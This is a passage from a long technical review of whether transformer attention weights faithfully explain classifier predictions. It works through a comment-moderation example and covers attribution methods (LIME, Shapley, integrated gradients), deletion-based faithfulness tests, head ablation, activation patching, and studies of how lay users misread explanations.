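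Such models do exist. On film reviews, the adversary behind the table's last row itself scored an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, where the maximum is 0.69. In general, though, moving the weights away from the original's reduced accuracy more than Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the existence of such models should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

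They put more emphasis on the simple model's score of 0.700 with the adversary's weights, and took it as evidence that attention learns something real about the task in ordinary training. The score supports that, but a faithful explanation has to match the model that made the prediction, and weights can be useful to a different model without doing so. The adversary is also a working classifier, and its attention map would be a poor guide to which words in a review express an opinion. A reader given one map can't tell which of the two models it came from.

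### Which premises hold for transformers

Jain and Wallace drew their main conclusions from recurrent networks with one attention layer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same design. Serrano and Smith varied the design but did not test transformers either. Both sides' results may not apply to BERT, because it has many heads, layers and residual connections. Bibal and colleagues list 22 later experimental contributions to the debate, of which only nine include a transformer.

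Attention's weak agreement with other measures also seems to hold in transformers. Abnar and Zuidema found it for ordinary attention in both of the transformers mentioned in the previous section. But it is now doubtful whether disagreement proves anything. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods, on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, and found only slight agreement among any of them. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement should not be used to test an explanation. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that such a test assumes one of the methods is already nearly ideal. Both of the original papers had accepted this test. The objection has less force against Jain and Wallace's own results, since their two comparison measures agreed fairly well with each other. It also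 gives no reason to trust attention.

Whether changing the attention weights changes the prediction depends on the task and on how many weights one changes. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, trained recurrent networks with equal attention weights. Classifiers of single texts lost about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on average. On a task where the network had to predict whether the first of two sentences implies the second, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among the three labels would achieve.

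Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to how the weights are computed. With a single text, the score that sets a word's weight depends only on that word's vector, so attention acts much like a volume control on each word. With two texts, the score also depends on the other text. They conclude that attention can explain predictions about pairs of texts but not about single texts.

The collapse on sentence pairs probably exaggerates this contrast. In the network tested, the second sentence could influence the answer only through the attention weights on the first. Making those weights equal therefore removed all information about the second sentence, and a network given only one sentence of a pair can do little better than chance. The collapse shows that the network needed attention, but a part of a network can be necessary without its weights giving a readable explanation of the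 decision.

The same distinction matters for transformers. Bibal and colleagues, citing the same work, report that altering the weights of self-attention networks does considerable damage, as expected, because [CLS] relies on attention. Yet many single heads hardly matter (see the previous section). A map of one head may therefore well not show anything the prediction needs, though a map of all the attention in a transformer would.

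Some transformers can also reach the same accuracy with very different attention. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, cite a study of small transformers that learned to recognise properly nested brackets. Ordinary training led to widely different solutions, and the attention pattern of a single layer could be nearly random without much loss of accuracy. These models are closer than shuffled weights to what Wiegreffe and Pinter had asked for, because training produced them.

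Both of their objections also apply to transformers. A transformer's attention weights are even less independent of the rest of the model than a recurrent network's, because a change in one layer alters the queries and keys in all the layers above it. Brunner and colleagues proved that, for long texts, more than one set of weights gives the same output, although their effective attention removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output.

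### What the weights leave out

Lopardo and colleagues used proofs instead of experiments. They analysed a small transformer with one layer, several heads and a linear last step, and worked out what other explanation methods would give for it, which allows an exact comparison with attention.

One of these methods is LIME, which hides random sets of words behind a placeholder, records the new scores and fits a simple formula with one coefficient per word. For a model with one head, a long text and no repeated words, the coefficient of token *t* comes close to

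1.5 × (αₜ w·vₜ − αₜ′ w·vₜ′)

where αₜ is the token's attention weight, vₜ its value vector and w the weights of the last layer. The symbols with a prime are the same quantities for a placeholder in that position. In words, LIME compares what a token adds to the raw number with what a placeholder would add.

Head A shows the difference, although three tokens are too few for the formula to be accurate. Suppose again that the last layer uses only the first entry of the head's output, so "idiot" adds 1.46 and "not" adds −0.54. If a placeholder would add 0.2, the formula gives coefficients of 1.89 for "idiot" and −1.11 for "not". Their attention weights are 0.73 and 0.18.

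The formula contains the attention weight, so the map is related to the result. But it also contains the value vector vₜ and the last layer's weights w, which make LIME's coefficients positive or negative, a distinction the map doesn't show. If w·vₜ is zero, the token adds nothing to the score, however dark it is on the map.

Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient too. A change in a token's embedding affects the score in two ways: it changes the value vector, and it changes how the head distributes its weights. The second effect is proportional to

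αₜ (w·vₜ − Σₛ αₛ w·vₛ)

so it depends on how much the token's push differs from the average push. In head A the pushes are 1 for [CLS], −3 for "not" and 2 for "idiot", with a weighted average of 1.02. The expression comes to 0.72 for "idiot" and −0.72 for "not". A small rise in either word's scaled dot product would therefore move the score equally far, in opposite directions, even though "idiot" has four times the weight. The formula also explains why changing the weights does so little in some networks. If all the pushes are nearly the same, the difference in the brackets is close to zero for every token.

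In a sentiment example from the same paper, only two methods, averaging the heads and taking the largest weight across heads, ranked "popular" as the most important word. Every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one version of the gradient showed it as negative.

The proofs cover a single layer without residual connections or feed-forward layers, so they don't extend directly to BERT. As a first check on a deeper model, Lopardo and colleagues trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME's coefficients with the average first-layer attention for one negative film review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. One review is weak evidence, but the result fits the theory, in which a large attention weight can accompany a large effect in either direction.

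How a network computes its attention weights may also affect how well they explain a prediction. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, ranked the vectors entering an attention layer by weight and measured how much information each rank carried about the model's output. Weight and information agreed more closely when a small network computed the weights (additive attention) than when scaled dot products did, which is the method transformers use. However, none of the models was a transformer, and in classification the scaled dot product took a simplified form without a query, so this is at most weak evidence about transformers. When two weights were close, their order didn't reliably show which vector was more informative, so a reader shouldn't make much of small differences in shading.

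### One attention mechanism, two results

Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, tested an attention map by intervening on a model that detects fake voices, and the results differed between inputs. In this model, six groups of hand-designed sound measurements supply the queries, which attend to 13 layers of a large speech transformer. Each weight in the map therefore applies to a layer, not to a word or moment in a recording.

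Won removed each of the 13 layers in turn from the attention step and recorded how much the error rate rose. If the map is faithful, removing the layers with the highest weights should raise the error rate most. This held for replayed recordings of real voices, where the rank correlation between a layer's weight and the rise in error was 0.62 (p = 0.03). For computer-generated voices, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 layers. Won warns against treating it as evidence of a reverse relationship.

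When Won recomputed the attention map from random samples of the recordings, the versions had a rank correlation of 0.99. This stability shows that the model distributes its attention consistently, but not that the prediction depends on where the attention goes.

In a second intervention, Won removed everything the attention step contributed to the decision, and the results suggest an explanation for the split. The error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for computer-generated voices. The weights were informative where the model used the attention step's output, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter would have predicted from their test with equal weights.

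This result comes from a single detector of an unusual kind. Neighbouring layers of a speech transformer also contain overlapping information, so removing one may do little harm even if the model uses it, and the test may have missed a relationship for computer-generated voices. Still, the result suggests that engineers who check a moderation classifier's maps should report separate results for plain insults, negated insults and quotations. A map could help explain why "You are an idiot" scores highly without helping to explain the score for "You are not an idiot", and one average over all comments would hide this.

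### Senses of "explanation"

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is, as Wiegreffe and Pinter said. In one sense, an explanation makes part of a model's workings visible in a form people can understand. Attention weights do this, and the existence of other possible weights doesn't make them false.

In another sense, an explanation is a plausible reason for a prediction, like the reasons people give for their own past actions. Here too, a second plausible reason does not count against the first. Jain and Wallace did not ask people what they found convincing, so their experiments do not test plausibility. But plausibility alone is a low standard for checking a model. Bibal and colleagues report a finding by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that attention maps can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the people who read them.

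Jain and Wallace used a stricter definition, asking whether the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction. Under this definition, their argument is stronger. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that it then matters whether other weights would give the same prediction, and they found with their own adversary that other weights sometimes do. The later work on transformers gives no reason to reverse this judgement.

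Wiegreffe and Pinter's best objection even supports this conclusion. If attention weights mean nothing apart from the rest of the network, the weights alone can't show the cause of a prediction. According to Bibal and colleagues, Grimsley and colleagues (2020) similarly argued that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, because one cannot isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model.

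A moderator would therefore need to know what the classifier does when the word "idiot" changes in "You are not an idiot" before telling the commenter that the site removed the comment because of that word.

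## Testing which words a prediction depends on

A prediction depends on a word if changing that word, and nothing else, changes the score. An engineer can test this by editing the comment and running the classifier again. Suppose the moderation classifier gives these scores for "abusive":

| Text | Score | Effect of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| You are not an idiot | 0.82 | |
| You are not an | 0.06 | "idiot" raised the score by 0.76 |
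| You are an idiot | 0.91 | "not" lowered the score by 0.09 |

Head A's attention map showed weights of 0.73 for "idiot" and 0.18 for "not", both in the same colour. The deletion scores can be positive or negative, so they show that the two words push the prediction in opposite directions. They are also in the same units as the 0.5 threshold. The site would have left the comment up without "idiot" but would still have removed it without "not". The classifier responds to "not", though far too weakly to change the decision.

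The sizes of these effects depend somewhat on the scale, because the softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1. Before the softmax, the raw number for "abusive" minus the one for "not abusive" is 1.5 for the full comment, −2.8 without "idiot" and 2.3 without "not". On that scale, "idiot" has about five times the effect of "not", compared with eight times for the scores after the softmax.

Deleting one word at a time can also miss an obvious dependence on several words together. Suppose "You stupid idiot" scores 0.95, but 0.93 if only one insult is deleted and 0.05 if both are. Each insult then gets an effect of only 0.02, although deleting both lowers the score by 0.90.

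### Attribution methods

Shapley values deal with this problem by deleting words in every possible combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are words, and v(S) is the score when the text contains only the words in the set S. The value for word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of words and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out word *i*. This is the average change from adding the word, over every order in which the words could arrive. In "You stupid idiot", each insult adds 0.88 if it arrives before the other and 0.02 if it arrives after, so both get 0.45.

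Suppose the words "You are an" score 0.07 on their own. If they stay fixed in "You are not an idiot", adding "idiot" raises the score by 0.84 without "not" and by 0.76 with it, an average of 0.80. Adding "not" lowers the score by 0.01 without "idiot" and by 0.09 with it, an average change of −0.05. The two averages add up to 0.75, the difference between the full sentence's score of 0.82 and the fixed words' score of 0.07.

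The drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added word. Five words have 32 subsets and 20 words have over a million. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, calculated exact values only for sentences of up to 15 tokens. SHAP, a widely used framework, estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

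Gradient methods need much less computation. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of a token's input embedding by the gradient for that entry and adds up the results. The sum estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, and it is exact only for a linear model. For example, a model with one input might have an output that equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so the attribution is 0, even though removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0.

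Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a row of mask tokens, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by 2 gives the correct answer of 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. But most points on the path are blends of a word and a mask token, which no real text could produce.

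Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the raw number for a label and works backwards. At each layer it divides the number among the inputs according to how much each one added, keeping the total the same. Suppose again that the first entry of head A's output is the raw number for "abusive" minus the one for "not abusive". It comes to 1.01, which splits into 0.09 from [CLS], −0.54 from "not" and 1.46 from "idiot". The method then passes these amounts further back. Its original rules were for image networks and did not suit attention, where the weights and the value vectors both depend on the text. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) describes how the method was adapted. Researchers first combined relevance with attention gradients, then worked on the numerical problems caused by softmax and layer normalisation. A 2024 method called AttnLRP added rules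 for multiplying matrices.

Other methods multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the raw number with respect to that weight. In head A the gradients are 1, −3 and 2, so the products are again 0.09, −0.54 and 1.46. However, Grad-SAM, the version that Eggen and colleagues build on, first sets negative gradients to zero. "Not" then gets 0, so the picture wrongly shows it as having no effect.

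A word's positive and negative attributions can also cancel out when averaged across many texts. If "not" lowers the score by 0.3 in one comment and raises it by 0.3 in another, its average attribution is 0. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which examines a dementia classifier, therefore calculates two averages for each word, one with the signs and one without.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

These methods often disagree, so researchers need a way to check them. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turns deletion into two tests of faithfulness. If m(x) is the score of the predicted label for text x, and r is the set of highlighted words, then

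comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing it destroys the prediction, and low sufficiency, because the highlighted words by themselves are enough to reproduce it. With a few more invented scores, the running example gives:

| Highlight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score of highlight alone | Sufficiency |
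|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| not | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| not, idiot | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

"Idiot" alone does best on both tests. Adding "not" to the highlight makes its scores slightly worse, although the commenter would complain that the classifier gave "not" too little weight. Words that support the label score well on these tests, so the tests are a poor way to find out whether an explanation has left out something that counts against the label.

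An explanation can also leave out context that supports the label. HateXplain is a set of social media posts in which people marked the words that justify a label of hateful or offensive. On these posts, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that masking the words chosen by integrated gradients greatly lowered accuracy. The method did this by picking a narrow set of toxic keywords, and it missed other words that mattered in context.

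Most attribution methods score every word instead of choosing a few. *ERASER* therefore removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the changes. For film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random scores, 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME. On checking claims against source texts, attention got 0.037, hardly better than the 0.034 for random scores, while LIME got 0.212. The attention scores came from an extra layer on top of BERT and a recurrent network, so the figures do not measure BERT's own attention heads. LIME also has an advantage because it computes its scores by hiding words, much as the test does.

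One can also remove words in the opposite order, starting with the least important. If the ranking is right, removing these words should hardly change the score. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which derives attributions from a classifier's activations, reports results for both orders.

### Text the model has never seen

People rarely post "You are not an" as a comment, so the classifier's score of 0.06 could be partly due to the sentence being incomplete. The score of 0.91 for "You are an idiot" is easier to trust because deleting "not" happens to leave an ordinary sentence.

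Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, made this objection more precise. An older version held that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the text looked strange. They argued that this is not ambiguous for a single trained model, since removing the words did change its score. They were concerned that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, when its output on text unlike anything in training also depends on chance factors such as the random numbers that training started from.

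The clearest example is a classifier trained on single words. A word's importance is measured by replacing it with a mask token and comparing the two scores. Since each input is only one word, the comparison is always with the score for a lone mask token. The classifier never saw that input during this training, so every attribution depends on a score it had no chance to learn.

Hase and colleagues then tested several ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two classification tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how much accuracy fell. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference had to come from the method. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with mask tokens or changed the attention mask so that other tokens could not attend to those words. For BERT on film sentences, setting embeddings to zero lowered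 accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens. For RoBERTa, cutting words out of the text lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than changing the attention mask.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) also hides words through the attention mask, which leaves the positions of the other words unchanged. In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) prefer to replace words with BERT's token for unknown words. In one of their sentences, the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07. It rose to 0.12 when they deleted the "is" between them, but only to 0.08 when they replaced "is" with the unknown token. They advise against mask tokens because BERT was originally trained to fill them with suitable words, so the model may partly restore what the test removed. Hase and colleagues did not test the unknown token, so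 the two papers don't establish which method is better.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) develops another proposal, which is to remove words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its attribution. This uses all the scores without a cut-off, but it keeps more of the text for a method that gives every word a high score, so the comparison has to control for the amount kept. It also "removes" a word by multiplying its embedding by zero, which was one of the more damaging options in the tests by Hase and colleagues.

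Their own solution was to add to the training data a copy of each text with the same label but most of the words missing. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on incomplete text rose by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness often fell sharply. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, for example, it dropped from 55.8 to 31.6 points when they searched for the best highlight by trying random sets of words. The ordinary models' high scores had therefore come partly from how easily strange inputs disrupted their predictions.

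Retraining suits a team that is still building its classifier. It can't explain why the site removed a particular comment, because the retrained model is not the one that made the decision. Substituting an ordinary word is simpler in that case. "You are not an expert" is a normal sentence, and if it scores 0.05, the engineer has good evidence that "idiot" caused the removal. Somebody has to choose the substitute, though, and should try several.

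### Switching off heads and replacing their outputs

An engineer can also test parts of the model this way, by setting one attention head's output to zero and reading the new score. In an early study, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig switched off heads in a translation model and in a BERT classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed heads one at a time from the translation model's encoder, only 8 of the 96 removals significantly changed translation quality, and half of those improved it. BERT still performed adequately when any single layer kept only its best head.

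They then removed heads from the whole model, starting with those that seemed to matter least, judging by gradients. They could remove about 40% of BERT's heads and 20% of the translation model's without a noticeable drop in performance, but removing more made it fall sharply. These results are averages over a dataset, which can stay the same while individual decisions change. To learn whether head A affected the prediction for "You are not an idiot", the engineer has to switch it off for that comment.

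A head can contribute to a prediction even if switching it off barely changes the score. Suppose two heads both pass on information from "idiot". Switching off either one lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.80, but switching off both lowers it to 0.30. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review this and other complications. Some "backup" heads become active only when another head is missing. One head may do several unrelated jobs, so removing it shows that it matters without showing what it does. Setting a head's output to zero may also give later layers an input they never receive in normal use. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset reduces this problem but does not remove it. Kadem and Zheng still consider intervention better evidence than attention maps, which seems right. They credit Michel and colleagues with showing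 that 70–90% of BERT's heads can be removed, but the original paper supports only 40%.

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output for a different text. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) lists the steps, which work as follows for the moderation classifier. The engineer runs "You are not an idiot" and stores head A's output. The engineer then runs "You are not an expert", and runs it once more with the stored output in place of head A's own. Suppose the raw number for "abusive" minus the one for "not abusive" is 1.5 for the original comment, −3.0 for the "expert" version and −0.3 after the replacement. The share recovered is

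(−0.3 − (−3.0)) / (1.5 − (−3.0)) = 2.7/4.5 = 60%

Head A's output alone makes up 60% of the difference between the two comments' scores, but the score reaches only 0.43, so the site would leave the comment up. Both texts are ordinary sentences, which is an advantage over deletion, but the combination of activations may be one that no real text would produce.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) applied this method to a sentiment classifier that had learned to use certain names as a shortcut to the label. It traced the shortcut to the first feed-forward layer and a few attention heads, one of which attended strongly to the names. An attention map of that head would have highlighted the names, but it could not have shown that the head affected the label, and it would have left out the feed-forward layer.

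The shares recovered by different heads need not add up to 100%. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examined a language model that gave wrong answers after seeing examples with misleading labels. Replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels raised the probability of the right answer from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 for the prompt with correct labels. The four most effective heads recovered 87.6% of the difference, and the top eight recovered more than 100%. So if head A recovers 60%, the other heads may together recover more or less than 40%.

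### Attribution built from attention

Attention weights can be part of an explanation, even though they are not a complete one. Mylonas and colleagues considered many ways to turn them into one score per word. One can average the heads, multiply them or choose one, do the same with the layers, and then take the word scores from the result in one of four ways, such as using the [CLS] row. For BERT-base, this gives 784 possible explanations of the same prediction. Their method, OPTIMUS, tries them all on each text and keeps the most faithful one.

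Mylonas and colleagues measure faithfulness by replacing each word in turn and recording the change in the score. The change counts in the explanation's favour if replacing a word with a positive attribution lowers the score, or replacing one with a negative attribution raises it. Otherwise it counts against the explanation. They divide each change by the word's rank, to give the top words more influence, and average the results. With the deletion scores above, attributions of 0.73 for "idiot" and 0.18 for "not" give a faithfulness of (0.76 − 0.09/2)/2 = 0.36. If the attribution for "not" were −0.18, the result would be 0.40. Attention weights are never negative, so Mylonas and colleagues also tried the values before the softmax. Averaging these gave the worst results of any method, because many texts then had only negative attributions.

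The tests of OPTIMUS used seven datasets, including HateXplain. On HateXplain, its explanations of BERT's predictions scored 0.528 for faithfulness, compared with 0.487 for integrated gradients, 0.455 for a plain average of the attention weights and 0.180 for LIME. But OPTIMUS picks its explanation with the same measure that produced these scores, so a high score is to be expected. For agreement with the words that people had marked, integrated gradients scored 0.391, OPTIMUS 0.369 and the plain average 0.366. Across the datasets with such markings, choosing one combination in advance for all texts ranked better than choosing one for each text.

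Eggen and colleagues put attention into the Shapley formula. Instead of running the classifier on many subsets, they gave each subset a value based on attention weights multiplied by their positive gradients. They tested this on BERT classifiers and measured comprehensiveness by masking up to half of the tokens:

| Method | Short film sentences | Film sentences (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDb) | News topics (AG News) |
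|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention, [CLS] row | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.169 | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention and gradients, [CLS] row | 0.209 | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The version in the fourth row does about as well as SHAP and needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. On film reviews it has higher comprehensiveness than SHAP but worse sufficiency (0.208 against 0.179). Its improvement over raw attention comes from the gradients, and the game theory contributes little. In this version, a subset's value is the sum of its words' values, so a word adds the same amount whatever the other words are. As Eggen and colleagues point out, the Shapley formula then returns the values it was given, apart from their scale.

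They also combined attention with concept directions, which separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from other examples in the embedding space. Their score measures how often moving the embeddings in that direction makes a label more likely, and it gives more weight to the parts of the input that [CLS] attends to. They tested it only on images. In the deeper layers, the concept they expected to matter most for a class usually scored highest, but they had no independent way to check the scores.

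In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would mark as important. For each token, its inputs are the attention weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, 24 weights in all. Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives the F1 score for agreement with the words people marked.

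| Method | Film sentences (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of 12 established methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet came first on all three tasks. Its lead on the grammar task is less impressive, because random choice beat every established method there and the low end of ExpNet's margin of error (±0.079) nearly reaches the random score.

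The bigger problem is that agreement with people measures plausibility. Mihaila prefers it because of the weaknesses in deletion tests described above, but those weaknesses do not make it a measure of faithfulness. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change to the training of a brain-scan classifier raised the share of highlighting inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. One faithfulness test improved slightly (0.73 to 0.78), another got slightly worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and a third stayed at 0.57. This was a single image model without attention heads, and the differences in faithfulness are small compared with the variation between test runs. The result shows that better-placed highlights do not guarantee greater faithfulness, but not how often the two diverge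 for text.

ExpNet provides a better example for text. In BERT's last layer, as noted earlier, the weights from ordinary tokens to [CLS] cannot affect the label. Yet on HateXplain, the version of ExpNet that used only these weights agreed best with people's markings, with an F1 score of 0.503. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly. For "You are not an idiot", ExpNet might well highlight "idiot" and happen to be right. But if the classifier removed a harmless comment because of its dialect, ExpNet could easily highlight the rudest word instead, because it is trained to imitate people's markings.

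## What an explanation must do for a lay user

Deleting and replacing words showed that "idiot" caused the removal of "You are not an idiot", and that "not" lowered the score too little to prevent it. Whether these findings are a good explanation depends on who receives them and what that person has to do next.

### Developers, moderators and commenters

| Person | Task | Question about the removed comment |
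|---|---|---|
| Developer of the classifier | Find and fix faults | Does the model handle negated insults badly in general? |
| Moderator | Decide when to rely on the label | Is this a kind of comment the classifier often gets wrong? |
| Commenter | Understand the decision and contest it if it is wrong | Why did the site remove this, and what would have changed the result? |

The developer has a copy of the model and can test a guess on thousands of comments. A misleading picture wastes some time but does little other harm, as long as the developer runs the test.

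The moderator is an expert on abuse and the site's rules, but a lay user of the classifier. The moderator needs little help seeing that "You are not an idiot" is harmless, but does need help choosing which of several hundred removals to review. A note that the classifier often misjudges negated insults may be more useful for that than any explanation of a single score.

The commenter sees one decision, can't rerun the classifier, and already knows what the comment meant. An explanation has to work the first time this person sees it, without training in how to interpret it or other explanations to compare it with.

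### Outcomes that researchers can measure

Comprehension is how well people can answer questions about an explanation, including questions about what it leaves open. Researchers do not agree on how to test it. Xuan, Small and colleagues report in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that some earlier studies asked people to name the most important feature, while others asked them to work out the model's output for a changed input. The second task is harder. Someone could correctly name "idiot" as the most important word and still not know how the classifier would label "I was an idiot to doubt you".

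Predicting the model's behaviour on new texts is therefore worth measuring separately. So is error detection, the share of wrong labels that people notice.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the labels that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. A single accuracy figure can hide a failure here. Suppose a moderator reviews 100 removals, of which 80 are correct and 20 are mistakes:

| | Correct removals upheld | Mistakes reversed | Right decisions in total |
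|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With an explanation | 78 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 82 |

The explanation improves the moderator's accuracy by two points, but mostly by making the moderator agree with the classifier more often. The moderator now leaves sixteen harmless comments removed, compared with ten without the explanation.

The outcome that most directly serves the commenter is a successful appeal, in which the site restores a comment it should not have removed. A study would also have to count rightly removed comments that the site restored, because an explanation that only taught people to write persuasive appeals would raise both numbers. An appeal's success depends on much besides the explanation, such as whether anyone at the site reads the appeal.

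### Feeling that one understands

In many studies, researchers ask people what they think of an explanation. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, for example, people rate whether it is understandable and meets their needs. These ratings are useful to designers, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but the ratings are poor evidence of understanding. Psychologists have found that people tend to feel they understand a topic in far more depth than they do. For example, a person may feel sure of how a lock works until someone asks for the steps. This is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

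People's feeling of understanding can exceed or fall short of their measured understanding. According to Xuan and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues found that people who saw scores for the features behind a single prediction overestimated how well they understood the system. Cheng and colleagues found that showing people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm improved their measured understanding but did not make them feel they understood it any better.

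Xuan and colleagues ran an experiment that separates what an explanation states from what readers add to it. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw four explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI):

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
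- a plot of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied
- a sentence giving new values for two measurements that would have led to a low-risk prediction (a counterfactual explanation)
- the complete model, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For instance, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important measurement, but not whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show whether each measurement raised or lowered it.

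On the statements that the explanation settled, 85% of participants were right about the plot, 68% about the bar chart, 53% about the counterfactual sentence and 50% about the complete model. They did much worse on the statements that the explanation left open, where the best result was 39%, for the counterfactual sentence. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. People who misread the bar chart were also more confident than people who recognised its limits.

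Participants rated the plot and the bar chart easiest to understand. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen two formats that people over-read more often than the counterfactual sentence.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that easy-to-understand explanations are also more misleading. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that being easy to understand doesn't stop an explanation from misleading people. In their regression, results on the open statements were not significantly worse for either chart than for the complete model, even though people found the complete model hard. Each explanation had only one statement of each kind, so some of the differences may also come from the choice of statements.

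The experiment did not include texts or attention maps, but it is very relevant to them because both models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was correct. The mistakes therefore came from the readers, and more faithful explanations would not have prevented them. An attention map gives words a size but no direction, which is the same gap as in the bar chart, and there seems little reason to expect lay users to notice it more easily in shaded words than in bars.

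### What the commenter cannot learn from the shading

Suppose the site sends the commenter head A's map, with "idiot" dark and "not" pale. It leaves at least four reasonable questions unanswered.

| Commenter's question | Shading | Information that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the classifier consider "not"? | A weight of 0.18 in one head | "Not" lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.82 |
| Which rule did I break? | Nothing | The site's rule on insults, and its removal threshold of 0.5 |
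| How certain was the system? | Nothing | The score, and how often comments with similar scores are really abusive |
| What change would alter the result? | At most a guess | "You are not an expert" scores 0.05 |

The first answer matters most for an appeal. The commenter's best argument is that the sentence denies an insult. The deletion test supports this argument by showing how little the denial affected the classifier's output, which an attention weight from a single head cannot show.

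A useful explanation has to combine the rule from the site's policy with the classifier's estimate that the comment breaks it, because the classifier doesn't contain the rule.

The map cannot show certainty either, because the weights add up to 1 whatever the score. Comments that score 0.51 and 0.99 could produce the same map, although the first commenter has much more reason to expect a review to change the result.

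Dark shading on "idiot" might lead a user to think that removing the word would change the classification, which happens to be correct here. The same shading would suggest the same edit if the classifier reacted to every sentence that starts with "You are not", but the edit would not work then.

### How people explain things to one another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys research by philosophers and psychologists on what people want when they ask "why". Several of its conclusions help explain what is wrong with a full display of weights.

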